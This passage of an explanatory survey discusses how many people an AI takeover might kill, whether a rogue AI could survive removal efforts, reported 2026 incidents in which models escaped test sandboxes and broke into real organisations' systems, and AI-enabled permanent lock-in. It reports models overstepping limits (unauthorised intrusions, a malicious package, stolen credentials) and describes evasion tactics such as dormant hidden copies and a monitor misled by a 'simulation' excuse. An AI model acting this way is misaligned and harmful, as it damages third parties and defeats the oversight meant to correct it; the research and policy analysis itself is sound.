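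The forecasts themselves are less reassuring than these arguments. The last column here divides the second forecast by the first.

| Median forecast for 2100 | More than 10% of people die within five years | Fewer than 5,000 people left | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| AI, experts on AI | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Nuclear weapons, superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |

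The ratios are only a rough guide to the chance that a catastrophe would end in extinction, because they compare medians from separate questions. But the superforecasters' ratio for AI is almost ten times their ratio for nuclear weapons. They thought a nuclear catastrophe was more likely, but they seem to have thought an AI catastrophe would be much harder to survive. This makes sense if an AI could keep causing harm after the first disaster.

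A survey after the tournament covered a longer period. Assuming that AI that could fully replace human labor arrived by 2070, the superforecasters' median chance of extinction was 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200. They apparently expected most of the danger to come more than 30 years after such AI arrived, which suggests a slow process or a late decision to kill more than an immediate strike. The experts' median rose only from 6% to 7%, so they expected most of the danger to come before 2100.

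The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress. That is a reason to distrust low forecasts that assume slow progress. The argument about remote populations doesn't assume slow progress, but it depends on what a very capable AI could do and on whether people would die only if the AI came looking for them.

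AISafety.info's *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* agrees that an AI might not bother to target remote groups but argues that its industry would kill them anyway. A nuclear explosion affects a limited area, and immunity can stop a pandemic, but an industrial economy run by AI might keep growing until it had used up the planet's surface, sunlight or raw materials.

A rough calculation shows how long this might take. People use about 20 trillion watts of power, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 trillion watts of sunlight. If nuclear-powered machines gave off heat equal to a tenth of that sunlight, they would eventually warm the surface by at least 6°C. This would require 600 times today's energy use, or a little over nine doublings. An economy that started at today's energy use and doubled every year, as the robot economy in *AI 2027* does at first, would get there in about nine years.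 Two more doublings would raise the warming to more than 20°C.

Remote communities could therefore go from hardship to unsurvivable conditions within a few years, even without being attacked. The calculation assumes that the AI wants to grow this much and keeps its industry on Earth, though tournament participants had suggested it might prefer to move into space. Solar panels on the ground would also add less heat than nuclear power, since the ground already absorbs most of the sunlight the panels would use.

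### Soares's case that everyone would die

Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the basic argument in *But why would the AI kill us?* He considers an AI that is completely indifferent to people and wants resources for something else. Living things contain useful energy and the sun contains far more, and the AI would have no reason to leave either alone. If it enclosed the sun to collect its energy, the Earth would freeze.

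Soares adds that people would be a threat even to an AI that had defeated them, since they had built one superintelligence and might build another. He thinks killing them would be easier for the AI than monitoring them forever. This conflicts with the argument about raccoons, but only for people who could rebuild advanced industry. A desert community couldn't build a rival AI for many generations, if ever.

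One objection is that people don't kill everything they have no use for. Soares replies that horse numbers fell sharply after the car was invented, and that many of the remaining horses survive because some people like them. People would similarly need the AI to care about them, and Soares thinks making an AI care even slightly, in a way that lasted as it became more capable, would be almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

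### Greenblatt's estimates

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, thinks extinction is much less certain. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), he guesses that if misaligned AI took over, it would kill about half of all living people on average, with about a 25% chance of extinction. He counts it as extinction only if every human dies within 300 years because of the takeover, so several generations could live under AI rule before the last people died.

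Greenblatt agrees with Soares that an AI with complete power and no reason to keep people alive would end up killing them, most likely through industrial growth. But he estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. If the AI planned to spread through space for billions of years, sparing people would probably reduce the resources it could eventually use by less than a billionth.

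Even a very weak motive might therefore be enough. The AI might care slightly about people because of something in its training. It might also expect others to reward it for sparing them, such as aliens it met later. Greenblatt includes "acausal" trade, in which parties that can never communicate cooperate because each can predict how the other reasons. He puts the chance of at least a weak motive at about 85%, and the chance that it would be too weak to help at about 20%. Together these give:

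0.85 × (1 − 0.20) ≈ 70%

After some adjustments, Greenblatt estimates a 15% chance that industrial growth would cause extinction. An AI with only a weak motive to protect people could still kill them if it was impatient, made a mistake, or was racing other AIs and could not risk any delay. It might also protect people but not the Earth. Greenblatt suggests that an AI could boil the oceans while keeping people alive in shelters it had built, where their survival would depend entirely on the AI.

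The takeover itself could also kill people, because mass killing might help an AI win or keep power. Greenblatt guesses that this would kill about a quarter of people on average if industrial growth didn't cause extinction, and adds a 5% chance of extinction. He adds 4% for an AI that wants people dead. The three causes add up to 24%, which he rounds to 25%.

He thinks a weaker AI would probably kill more people while taking over, because it would be less sure of winning otherwise. A sudden takeover by an overwhelmingly powerful system could therefore cause fewer deaths at first than a long struggle with a less capable one.

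### Where they disagree

Greenblatt and Soares mostly agree about what an indifferent AI would do, but disagree about how likely an AI is to be completely indifferent. Replying under Soares's essay, Paul Christiano put the chance of billions of deaths after a takeover closer to 50% than 99%. He noted that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people spend far more than that on things they hardly care about. Since sparing people would take so few of the AI's resources, he thinks even a tiny preference for or against them would matter more than what the AI could gain by killing them.

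Greenblatt's estimate requires an AI that will give up a small share of everything it could have, even when that share is enormous in absolute terms. A billionth of the reachable universe could still be a whole galaxy, and an AI that slightly liked people might like what it could do with a galaxy much more. Similarly, a person who likes peaches much more than apples might never buy an apple, however cheap apples are. Many people would refuse to wipe out a weaker species to gain a galaxy, but this is weak evidence about AI systems, which acquire their aims differently.

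Christiano thinks conflict among AI systems is the most likely reason people would die. A delay of a few days would hardly matter to a single AI in control, but it could decide a war between rival AIs. Soares expects such conflicts to be short, because one system could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If so, human survival would depend mainly on that system's preferences. In a longer war, people might die even if every AI would have preferred to spare them.

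Soares conceded in the same discussion that the essay covered only an utterly indifferent AI, and he did not claim to be highly confident that humanity would be left with no future at all. He thought it plausible, for example, that an AI might store people's brain states and sell them to aliens, though he would still call this death.

### Almost everyone or almost no one?

Greenblatt's average of 50% includes many cases in which some people die and others survive. John Clark Levin's *Shortform* (2026) argues that such cases are unlikely. He gives a 63% chance that superintelligence kills less than 1% of people, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%, and a 29% chance that it kills everyone or leaves only a tiny number in zoo-like conditions.

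These figures cover all outcomes, including those without a takeover. Levin estimates that, if there were a takeover, about 89% of people would die on average. The figures are consistent if the first group contains no takeovers, and if about half of people die in the middle group:

(29 + 0.5 × 8) ÷ (29 + 8) ≈ 89%

Levin doubts that billions of people would let AI-run industry destroy their environment without fighting back. They would either defeat the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. He also thinks their defenses would fail all at once. Hospitals keep deaths down in a pandemic until they are overwhelmed, and an army can protect civilians until it loses. After that, deaths could rise very quickly. He adds that AI systems may act irrationally, so a rogue AI might kill people even when it would give up almost nothing by sparing them.

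Levin compares this to airliner crashes. Most accidents kill nobody, about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and only a few kill an intermediate share. But everyone on an airliner goes through the same crash, unlike people spread across continents. Past disasters that spanned many places often had intermediate death tolls. The Black Death, for example, killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's population. Levin's pattern is more plausible for an AI that can reach every region and keep attacking. To do that, the AI would have to meet RAND's requirement of being able to operate without human help.

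## Could a hostile AI persist after people discover it?

An AI needs computers, electricity and repairs to keep attacking people, so people who discover it can try to cut these off. Depending on how well they succeed, the active danger could end within days or continue indefinitely.

### What an AI needs to keep running

An AI would need everything on Gruetzemacher's list (data centers, networks, robots, factories and electric power) to operate worldwide, but it might survive in one region with only some of these. People could replace the robots. The AI could pay them to change broken parts, deceive them about who they were working for, or rely on a government that refused to switch it off.

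Shutting down one data center wouldn't stop a widely used AI system. According to Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026), models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across several.

Computers can run unattended for years. In 2018, Microsoft sank a sealed container with more than 800 servers off Scotland's Orkney Islands and left it there for two years, during which nobody could repair them. The servers failed at about an eighth of the rate of similar ones on land.

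AI chips working at full load seem to wear out faster. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, faulty chips and chip memory interrupted the work about 220 times in 54 days. If each interruption had meant a dead chip, the yearly loss would have been:

220 ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 9%

At that rate, without replacements, half the chips would still work after about 7 years and a tenth after about 24. Some of the faulty chips probably recovered, so the real losses would be slower.

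The electricity would probably fail first. Operators have to balance a grid's supply and demand from moment to moment, and nobody has tested how long a national grid would last without them. In August 2003, alarm software failed in an Ohio control room, and the operators didn't realize they were losing power lines. About two hours later, a chain of failures cut power to some 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

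An AI might balance a grid as well as human operators do, but the grid would still need fuel and repairs. Gas power stations need a continuous supply from pipelines. Coal stations usually keep enough fuel for weeks or months, and nuclear reactors typically refuel every 18 to 24 months. Data centers have backup generators, but often with only a few days' fuel. A small site with its own solar panels and batteries could last for years, though it could run far less AI.

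### How long different systems could last

The durations in this table are rough inferences from the evidence above and below.

| System | What keeps it going | What would end it | How long it might last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on human maintenance | Staff, fuel deliveries and spare parts | People stop working for it, or die | Hours to months after the work stops |
| Survives as scattered copies | Computers that people use for other things | People find every copy or replace the computers | Years or decades, perhaps mostly dormant |
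| Has its own industry | Mines, power stations, robots and chip factories | People destroy enough of that industry | No built-in limit |

Turchin and Green, in *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe* (2017), describe a robot revolt that would end on its own. A computer virus with elements of AI, perhaps one that a military developed, would make self-driving cars, household robots and military drones attack people. The revolt would end when the machines ran out of energy and could no longer manufacture more.

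Turchin and Green don't estimate how long this would take. Small drones can fly for less than an hour on one charge, so the worst attacks might end within days if people cut the power. But a machine uses little energy while it stays still, so robots that recharged from solar panels could make some places dangerous for years. Land mines similarly kill people decades after a war, without a power supply or a factory making more of them.

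Ordinary malware shows how long scattered copies can survive. The Conficker worm infected millions of computers from late 2008, even though Microsoft had already released a fix for the flaw it exploited. Security researchers soon took control of the internet addresses it used to receive instructions, and its creators abandoned it. Six years later, it was still on nearly a million machines.

Emotet, a network of infected computers that criminals rented out, is a better example of an active opponent. Police in several countries seized its servers in January 2021 and deleted its software from infected machines that April, but Emotet was back by November.

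A hostile AI would be harder to hide than either of these. The strongest models need far more storage and computing power than a worm, and people would search for a dangerous AI much more thoroughly than they did for Conficker, which many owners of infected computers never noticed. Experiments on whether models can copy themselves have had mixed results, and success in a laboratory wouldn't show that the copies could survive such a search. But an AI could change its methods during the search, which Conficker couldn't do once its creators had lost control of it.

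Gruetzemacher thinks a highly capable AI would be most vulnerable just after it escaped, while it depended on a few identifiable computers and hadn't built up reserves. Less capable agents could also be hard to remove if enough of them were spread across cloud services and household devices.

An AI with its own industry could replace whatever it lost, so people would gain nothing by waiting for it to break down. But such an industry would be hard to acquire, because a single Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and each machine has more than 100,000 parts. An AI that controlled power stations and robots but couldn't make chips might last for years, but not centuries. It could use that time to build chip factories, or persuade people to build them.

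### Containment and removal

Gruetzemacher's response plan is for cases where regaining control is possible but extremely costly. Officials might not know whether they could regain control until they tried.

The plan has two steps. In containment, people cut off enough of what the AI depends on to stop it from acting freely. In "threat neutralization", they remove it, and only then do they reconnect what they cut off. Gruetzemacher sorts containment measures into three classes:

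- Class 0 measures affect at most one data center.
- Class 1 measures shut down groups of data centers, cut networks and disable robots.
- Class 2 measures shut down electric power and factories on a large scale, and could endanger billions of people who would lose food, water and medical care.

People should move up to a harsher class of measures only when the expected damage from the AI exceeds the damage from the measures. This rule is sensible, but it could protect a hostile AI that did little harm while it built up its industry, because officials who counted only the harm so far would never find a reason to cut the power.

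The order of the steps matters because an AI that can still spread may replace its copies almost as fast as people delete them. Suppose, for illustration, that there are a million copies, that each makes one new copy a week, and that people then delete 60% of the total. After *t* weeks, the number left is:

1,000,000 × (2 × 0.4)^*t*

The search would take about 62 weeks to reduce the AI to one copy. If people first cut the networks so that the AI couldn't spread, the same search would take about 15 weeks.

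Stopping early would waste most of this effort. After 10 weeks with the networks cut, about 105 copies would remain, and people might reasonably think they had won. If they then reconnected the networks and stopped searching, there would be a million copies again about 13 weeks later. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment before removing the threat returns people to where they started. It could even leave them worse off, because the AI would have learned from its first defeat, though people would have learned from it too.

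An AI that expected containment might leave dormant copies on household devices that would restart once news reports showed people were easing the restrictions. It might run very slowly on those devices. But most cities would be in serious trouble after a week without electricity, and a dormant copy can last for years without it.

The surest remedy is to keep the restrictions forever or replace all the affected computers and networks. Gruetzemacher doubts people would do this unless the damage had been close to existential, partly because a hidden AI would stay quiet and reconnecting would be tempting. People could start to recover while the AI was contained but still present, for example by restoring power but leaving the networks off. That recovery would be slower and less complete, and one careless country could undo it.

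These steps are for an adversary. For an accidental loss of control, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic cutoffs that operators can quickly reset.

### RAND's three last resorts

Michael Vermeer, who led RAND's study of extinction, told Vox that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without asking whether they would work. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three such options for countering an AI that has spread around the world, can survive without human maintenance, and is about to cause a catastrophe. Vermeer chose options that the United States might be able to carry out quickly, alone and with global effect.

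People could try to destroy the electronics that a hostile AI runs on by exploding a nuclear weapon in space. The explosion would send out an **electromagnetic pulse** that creates high voltages in wires and circuits below. At full strength, the pulse could put 500 volts across a piece of metal one centimeter long. But a windowless building with metal siding would reduce the field inside to a tenth of its strength outside, and large data centers may be well shielded. Nobody can know the real effect without setting off such a weapon.

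Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometers. Covering even a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, with gaps between them for the atmosphere to recover. The pulses might damage power grids more than data centers, which would hurt people as well as the AI. If the AI had shielded robots or backups, it might recover before people did. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a war and fire back.

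Shutting down the internet would make it harder for an AI to spread and coordinate its copies. One way to do this is for the largest network operators to withdraw the routes that traffic follows, but the United States would need control of nearly all of these operators, and most are probably foreign.

Another option is to shut down the top level of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. This might be easier, since nine of the twelve organizations that run it are based in the United States. But stored records would keep most lookups working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

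People could also disconnect the hardware. The internet has more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks meet, and more than 600 existing or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and the most important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private networks would remain. Any of these methods could also disrupt banking, emergency services, infrastructure and armed forces. The AI would still exist, and people would have to organize its removal without the internet.

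**Specialized AI.** Vermeer describes "digital vermin" that would multiply across computers and use up the processing power the rogue AI needed, and a "hunter/killer" AI that would find and delete the rogue AI's copies. These would do less damage than the other options and might be more likely to work, but they are highly speculative. A hunter/killer independent enough to beat a rogue AI might itself be hard to control. Its main advantage is that people could give it whole data centers, while the rogue AI might have to steal computing power from scattered devices.

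Vermeer suggests combining the options, for example by releasing the hunting programs first, then restricting the internet, and keeping the pulse for last. Gruetzemacher would rather contain the rogue AI first and use the hunting programs to remove it afterwards, because they don't immediately cut off anything it depends on. Either order has a drawback, because the hunting programs need connections to reach the rogue AI's copies, and the rogue AI can use the same connections to spread.

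Vermeer concludes that existing tools probably wouldn't work reliably against an AI that had already spread worldwide, and therefore recommends prevention and advance planning with other countries. The study doesn't rule out every response, because it left out local measures, such as cutting the power to data centers, and didn't assess what many countries could do together. Joint action may be the most promising response, but governments would have to agree about the threat.

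### The "robot insurgency" exercise

Starting in spring 2025, RAND ran a two-hour exercise four times to test how officials might handle such a crisis. A total of 50 participants played senior members of the US National Security Council (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2025).

In the first half, a cyberattack hits vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, a week later, the participants learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories, and their motives are unknown.

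The participants' biggest problem in the first half was working out who had attacked. If it was China, they wanted to treat the attack as an act of war and prepare for a move against Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's urgent help to lock down networks. They couldn't easily do both, so if they had wrongly blamed China, they could have lost the partner they needed most. They found some steps that made sense in either case, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that the attacker might have compromised.

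They also doubted that the government could shut down the right machines. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable, which ones they could safely disconnect, or how to coordinate with all the companies involved, some of them foreign. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far. They wanted a plan in advance, faster analysis of AI systems, and backups for critical infrastructure. One group pointed out that the AI might have compromised the phones and networks needed for the response.

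Two groups discussed what to ask of the public. Some participants thought civilians should help, perhaps by destroying dangerous machines. Others worried that civilians would destroy equipment the country needed.

The exercise is useful evidence about how officials might get stuck, but not about whether an AI could do these things, because RAND wrote the AI's success into the scenario. Two-thirds of the participants were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, though seven were current or former senior officials. The research on this subject also comes from a small group of people who are connected to each other. Vermeer co-wrote the exercise report with three others, and Gruetzemacher reviewed Vermeer's paper on last resorts before publication, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent teams would be.

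### Break-ins during tests in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had used an unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment and had then got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the models had been communicating and collaborating before the attack.

Anthropic then checked about 141,000 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations. The company later found a fourth incident. In each case, the model was instructed to break into a fictional target and told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes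 a separate incident in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave a Claude model internet access and the model took unauthorized actions.

None of the four incidents that Anthropic found resembles an AI trying to survive. In each run, a single copy of the model kept to its assigned task for 10 to 34 hours. In a fuller assessment in September, Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, coordinate with other copies or pursue other goals. The company had first blamed the incidents mostly on faulty test arrangements, but in this assessment it concluded that the models had also behaved recklessly and explained away signs that their targets were real.

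The incidents are more worrying as evidence of how long an intrusion can go unnoticed. The fourth happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. Two of the three organizations in the first group hadn't noticed anything until Anthropic told them, and the company was still trying to reach the third when it published its report.

One incident also shows that damage can continue after its source is removed. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, whose security systems deleted it after about an hour. By then, 15 real systems had installed it, and the model used credentials stolen from one of them to get into a security company's database.

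When Anthropic tested whether its current monitoring would have caught the incidents, its new live monitors reliably caught this kind of behavior. But another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it also accepted the model's explanation that everything was a simulation.

### Limited capability as the main safeguard

METR's assessments suggest that AI systems in 2026 could start to act outside human control but would struggle to keep doing so. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without their developers' permission. *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a summary of that report, says the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not to make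 it highly robust.

In October, METR researchers agreed with Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July 2026 (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their main reason was that the models' capabilities were limited, and they put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal risk report. It offers an informed judgment about one company's models but did not test whether those models could survive an attempt to remove them.

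AI's limited capabilities will protect people only while those limits last. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR also judged the risk from the July models to be low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Two weeks later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these abilities were also becoming harder to measure. Surviving a worldwide search would take some, though not all, of the same skills as AI research, such as writing software and managing large numbers of computers. If evaluators can't measure these skills well, they may not know when a model first becomes able to survive an attempt to remove it.

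## Could AI make a bad outcome permanent?

A hostile AI that survives every attempt to remove it might still break down later or change its aims. For the catastrophe to be permanent, the order it creates must also last. A dictator or a small group could also create such an order by using AI to rule.

Lock-in occurs when a state of the world includes institutions or machines that keep it from changing for a very long time. Change may still be possible under lock-in. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill points out that rulers may be able to change a society but never want to. Lock-in can also be good, as a lasting ban on weapons of mass destruction might be. Under Sienicki and Sienicki's definition, a bad lock-in counts as permanent disempowerment only if people have no realistic way out.

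### Singletons

Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines a "singleton" as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and has effective control over major features of its territory, such as taxation. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that people hardly noticed in daily life.

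An AI or a government with a decisive strategic advantage could form a singleton by stopping everyone else from catching up. Gradual disempowerment could produce a singleton more slowly, if the AI systems that replaced people came under a single authority.

A bad singleton could last longer than other bad governments because much of the pressure on a bad government comes from outside. Other countries may outcompete it or invade it. Its people may emigrate, or demand reform after seeing that life is better elsewhere. None of this can happen under a singleton, because nowhere is outside its control. Bostrom thinks a singleton will probably form eventually and would have large benefits, such as an end to arms races. He says it "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance and similar technologies stopped internal challengers from emerging.

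### Caplan on totalitarian regimes

The economist Bryan Caplan examines the role of outside pressure in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Totalitarian regimes try to control nearly every part of life to remake people. The main ones didn't last long. Nazi Germany fell after 12 years, and the Soviet Union and China became much less brutal after Stalin and Mao died. Caplan asks whether such regimes were bound to be brief or the world was lucky.

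Caplan thinks totalitarianism ended mostly by luck. The Nazis faced no serious opposition at home, and only military defeat removed them. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions to death, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good. He thinks totalitarianism ended in the Soviet Union and China because new leaders were unwilling to keep accepting the sacrifices it required.

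These leaders had lost faith partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can hide this by cutting its country off from the rest of the world, but the country then falls behind, perhaps so far that foreigners can overthrow the regime at little risk. A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma, since there would be no freer country to compare it with and no rival to keep up with.

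Caplan gives a 5% chance that such a government will emerge in the next 1,000 years and last for at least another 1,000. His estimate falls to 0.1% if the number of countries doesn't decrease, and rises to 25% if only one country is left. He calls these figures guesswork.

There is little historical evidence for them, and Caplan acknowledges that the collapse of the Soviet bloc is basically a single observation. North Korea also suggests that succession is a smaller obstacle than he thinks. Its ruling family has passed power from father to son twice, even with a much richer and freer country next door.

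Caplan worried less about AI in the chapter than about brain scans, genetic screening and longer lifespans. He thought better surveillance would add little, because ordinary dissidents were already easy to suppress and the main threat to these regimes came from secret skeptics within the ruling party. But AI could deal with the skeptics too, by replacing party officials.

### How AI might remove the usual causes of change

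MacAskill makes this case, as do Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person.

| What ended or changed past regimes | Example | How AI might remove it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rulers' deaths | China began to reform soon after Mao died | Medicine ends aging, or an AI rules | Rulers lose power for other reasons |
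| Succession fights | Leading Communists competed to replace Stalin | The same AI stays in charge indefinitely | A fault in that AI affects everything |
| Defections | Romania's army changed sides in 1989 | Loyal machines replace soldiers and officials | A hacker turns many machines at once |
| Revolt | Mass protests brought down the Shah of Iran in 1979 | Surveillance and overwhelming force | Rebels get capable AI of their own |
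| Foreign defeat | The Allies defeated Nazi Germany | No foreign powers remain | Rivals survive |
| Drifting values | Gorbachev loosened controls that earlier leaders had kept | The regime stores its original goals and checks its AI against them | The goals are unclear in new situations |

Ending aging would not by itself keep dictators in power much longer. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would rule only about four years longer without aging. Most dictators evidently lose power before they die of old age.

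Replacing soldiers and officials with loyal machines would make more difference. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a regime could save a copy of one perfectly loyal AI model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training an AI to imitate it, and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

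That regime might not be very stable. Finnveden and colleagues note that people's goals are partly about themselves, so copies of one person could come into conflict as each pursued its own happiness. A government of Stalin copies might be especially prone to this. Finnveden and colleagues expect AI systems designed for the purpose to be more reliable than copied people.

### How a regime could preserve its goals

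*AGI and Lock-in* breaks the problem into three parts: storing a set of goals, keeping an institution faithful to them, and defending it. Storage is the easiest of the three. Written laws leave gaps, and nobody can ask the writers of the Bible what they would think of a new technology, but a regime with AGI could store a whole mind that understood the regime's goals and could answer questions about them. MacAskill compares this to conjuring the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

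Copying protects the stored mind from damage. Suppose, for illustration, that each copy of a bit (a single 0 or 1) has a 1% chance of flipping in a year, and that a computer compares the copies every year and restores whatever most of them show. With three copies, the chance that most are wrong is:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

Each additional pair of copies makes an error much less likely. With 31 copies, a model of ten trillion bits would have about a 0.003% chance of even one lasting error in a million years. This assumes the errors are independent, which they wouldn't be if a fire destroyed all the copies together, so the regime would also have to keep them in different places.

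Even a perfectly stored AI might not stay faithful to its original values, because governing requires it to learn about the world, and what it learns could change those values. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a regime could regularly reset its AI systems to a tested state. For important decisions, it could start several fresh copies of the original, give each one a different summary of the situation, and compare their answers. It could also test its systems in simulated crises and examine their internal workings for signs of disloyalty.

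The third part, defense, assumes that the institution already dominates the world's economy and armed forces. It could then spread everything it needed across the planet, so that no local disaster could destroy it. It could also assign an AI to watch each person. At the 2022 prices they cite, renting roughly as much computing power as a human brain uses cost about $10 an hour. Watching 8.2 billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly six times the world's output. A hundredfold fall in price would reduce this to about 6% of output. But they doubt the institution would need to watch everyone so closely, since it would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or escaping into space.

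Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such an institution could pursue its goals for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They are most confident about millions of years, because a regime could last that long on Earth even if it gave up all economic and technological progress. They think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, unless it met aliens.

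These claims are about what is feasible, and *AGI and Lock-in* says little about how likely anyone is to do it. The argument is also theoretical, since no such institution has been tried. The paper treats its sections on storage and defense as solid but expresses less confidence that an institution could keep its AI faithful, because its arguments don't rule out every source of drift.

### How long a regime might last

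A simple calculation shows what "millions of years" would require. The numbers are illustrative. If a regime has the same chance *h* of ending each year, its chance of lasting *t* years is:

(1 − *h*)^*t*

| Yearly chance of ending | Average duration | Chance of lasting a century | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting a million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | 37% | 0.004% | Practically zero |
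| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 90% | 37% | Practically zero |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 99% | 90% | Practically zero |
| 0.0001% | 1 million years | 99.99% | 99.9% | 37% |

A regime with a 0.01% chance of ending each year would seem permanent to everyone living under it, since it would have a 99% chance of lasting a century. But its chance of lasting 100,000 years would be less than 1 in 20,000. As with the danger of extinction after a takeover, a constant risk of ending, however small, means the regime will eventually end.

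The 41 empires that the researcher Samuel Arbesman studied lasted 220 years on average, according to Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution*. Their lifetimes roughly fitted a constant risk of collapse, which would be about 0.45% a year. For a regime to last a million years on average, its annual risk would have to be about 4,500 times lower.

A larger study, of 324 premodern states, found a different pattern. Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* reports that the states' risk of ending rose steeply over their first two centuries and then leveled off. In either pattern, states didn't become steadily safer as they aged. None of them had AI, so their record is better evidence of how much AI would have to change things to make a bad outcome permanent than of whether it could.

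A regime would have a real chance of lasting forever only if its risk of losing power kept falling quickly enough. This might start with what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity", where leaders who were secure for 10 years use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. If each period had a 90% chance of success, the regime would have about a 17% chance of completing 17 periods, which would take it past a million years. But if the odds stayed at 90%, it would still fail eventually, because its chance of surviving every period would approach zero. Each period would have to be safer than the last by a wide enough margin to prevent this.

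The point of no return could come before anyone had the technology for a permanent regime, because the first leaders would only need to hold power until someone developed it.

### What could prevent lock-in

A world with several strong powers would keep much of the outside pressure that a singleton removes. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of an earlier book by MacAskill, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that a single AI could improve fast enough to leave all others behind, so he also doubts that one power will take over. Caplan similarly thought modern communications would stop anyone from monopolizing a breakthrough long enough to dominate the world. Both wrote before AI began to speed up its own development, so the possibility of a short but decisive lead deserves more weight now than they gave it.

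Having rival powers doesn't guarantee change either. MacAskill thinks defense could become so much easier than attack that each power would keep its territory indefinitely. Rival governments might also agree to have AI systems enforce a treaty that none of them could later break. People could still compare their country with others, as Soviet officials did, but this might not help them if AI systems had replaced the officials.

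A human regime would also fail to achieve lock-in if it couldn't make its AI loyal. Finnveden and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how to align advanced AI reliably, but they think a dominant regime would face an easier version of the problem, because it could use AI of only human-level ability, spend years checking it, and ban faster competitors. They expect misaligned AI would probably end up in charge if the regime failed to align its AI.

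They don't examine whether that AI's own rule would be stable. The AI would have a similar problem, since any more capable successor it built might not share its aims. Making exact copies of itself would be safer, but those copies would still have to learn, which might change their aims.

Rulers might also choose not to lock anything in. Finnveden and colleagues concede that perhaps almost nobody would build an institution whose goals they couldn't later change. MacAskill is less hopeful, because people have often tried to suppress rival beliefs, and because people who become dictators are more likely than others to be narcissistic or sadistic. But if a dictator could change an institution at will, its stability would depend on the dictator's own.

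### What could limit lock-in to centuries

Other weaknesses wouldn't stop a regime from taking hold, but they would give it some chance of ending or changing each year.

The meaning of a regime's goals could become unclear. An AI instructed to preserve democracy might have to decide whether a million copies of one AI should have a million votes. Fresh copies of the original AI could disagree, and their answers might depend on the order they heard the arguments in. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a cautious regime could choose an option that was clearly not disastrous and avoid the question in future. It could even ban philosophy and new technology to prevent such questions. A ban would work best if the regime had no rivals, since a regime that stopped developing while others continued would become easier to defeat.

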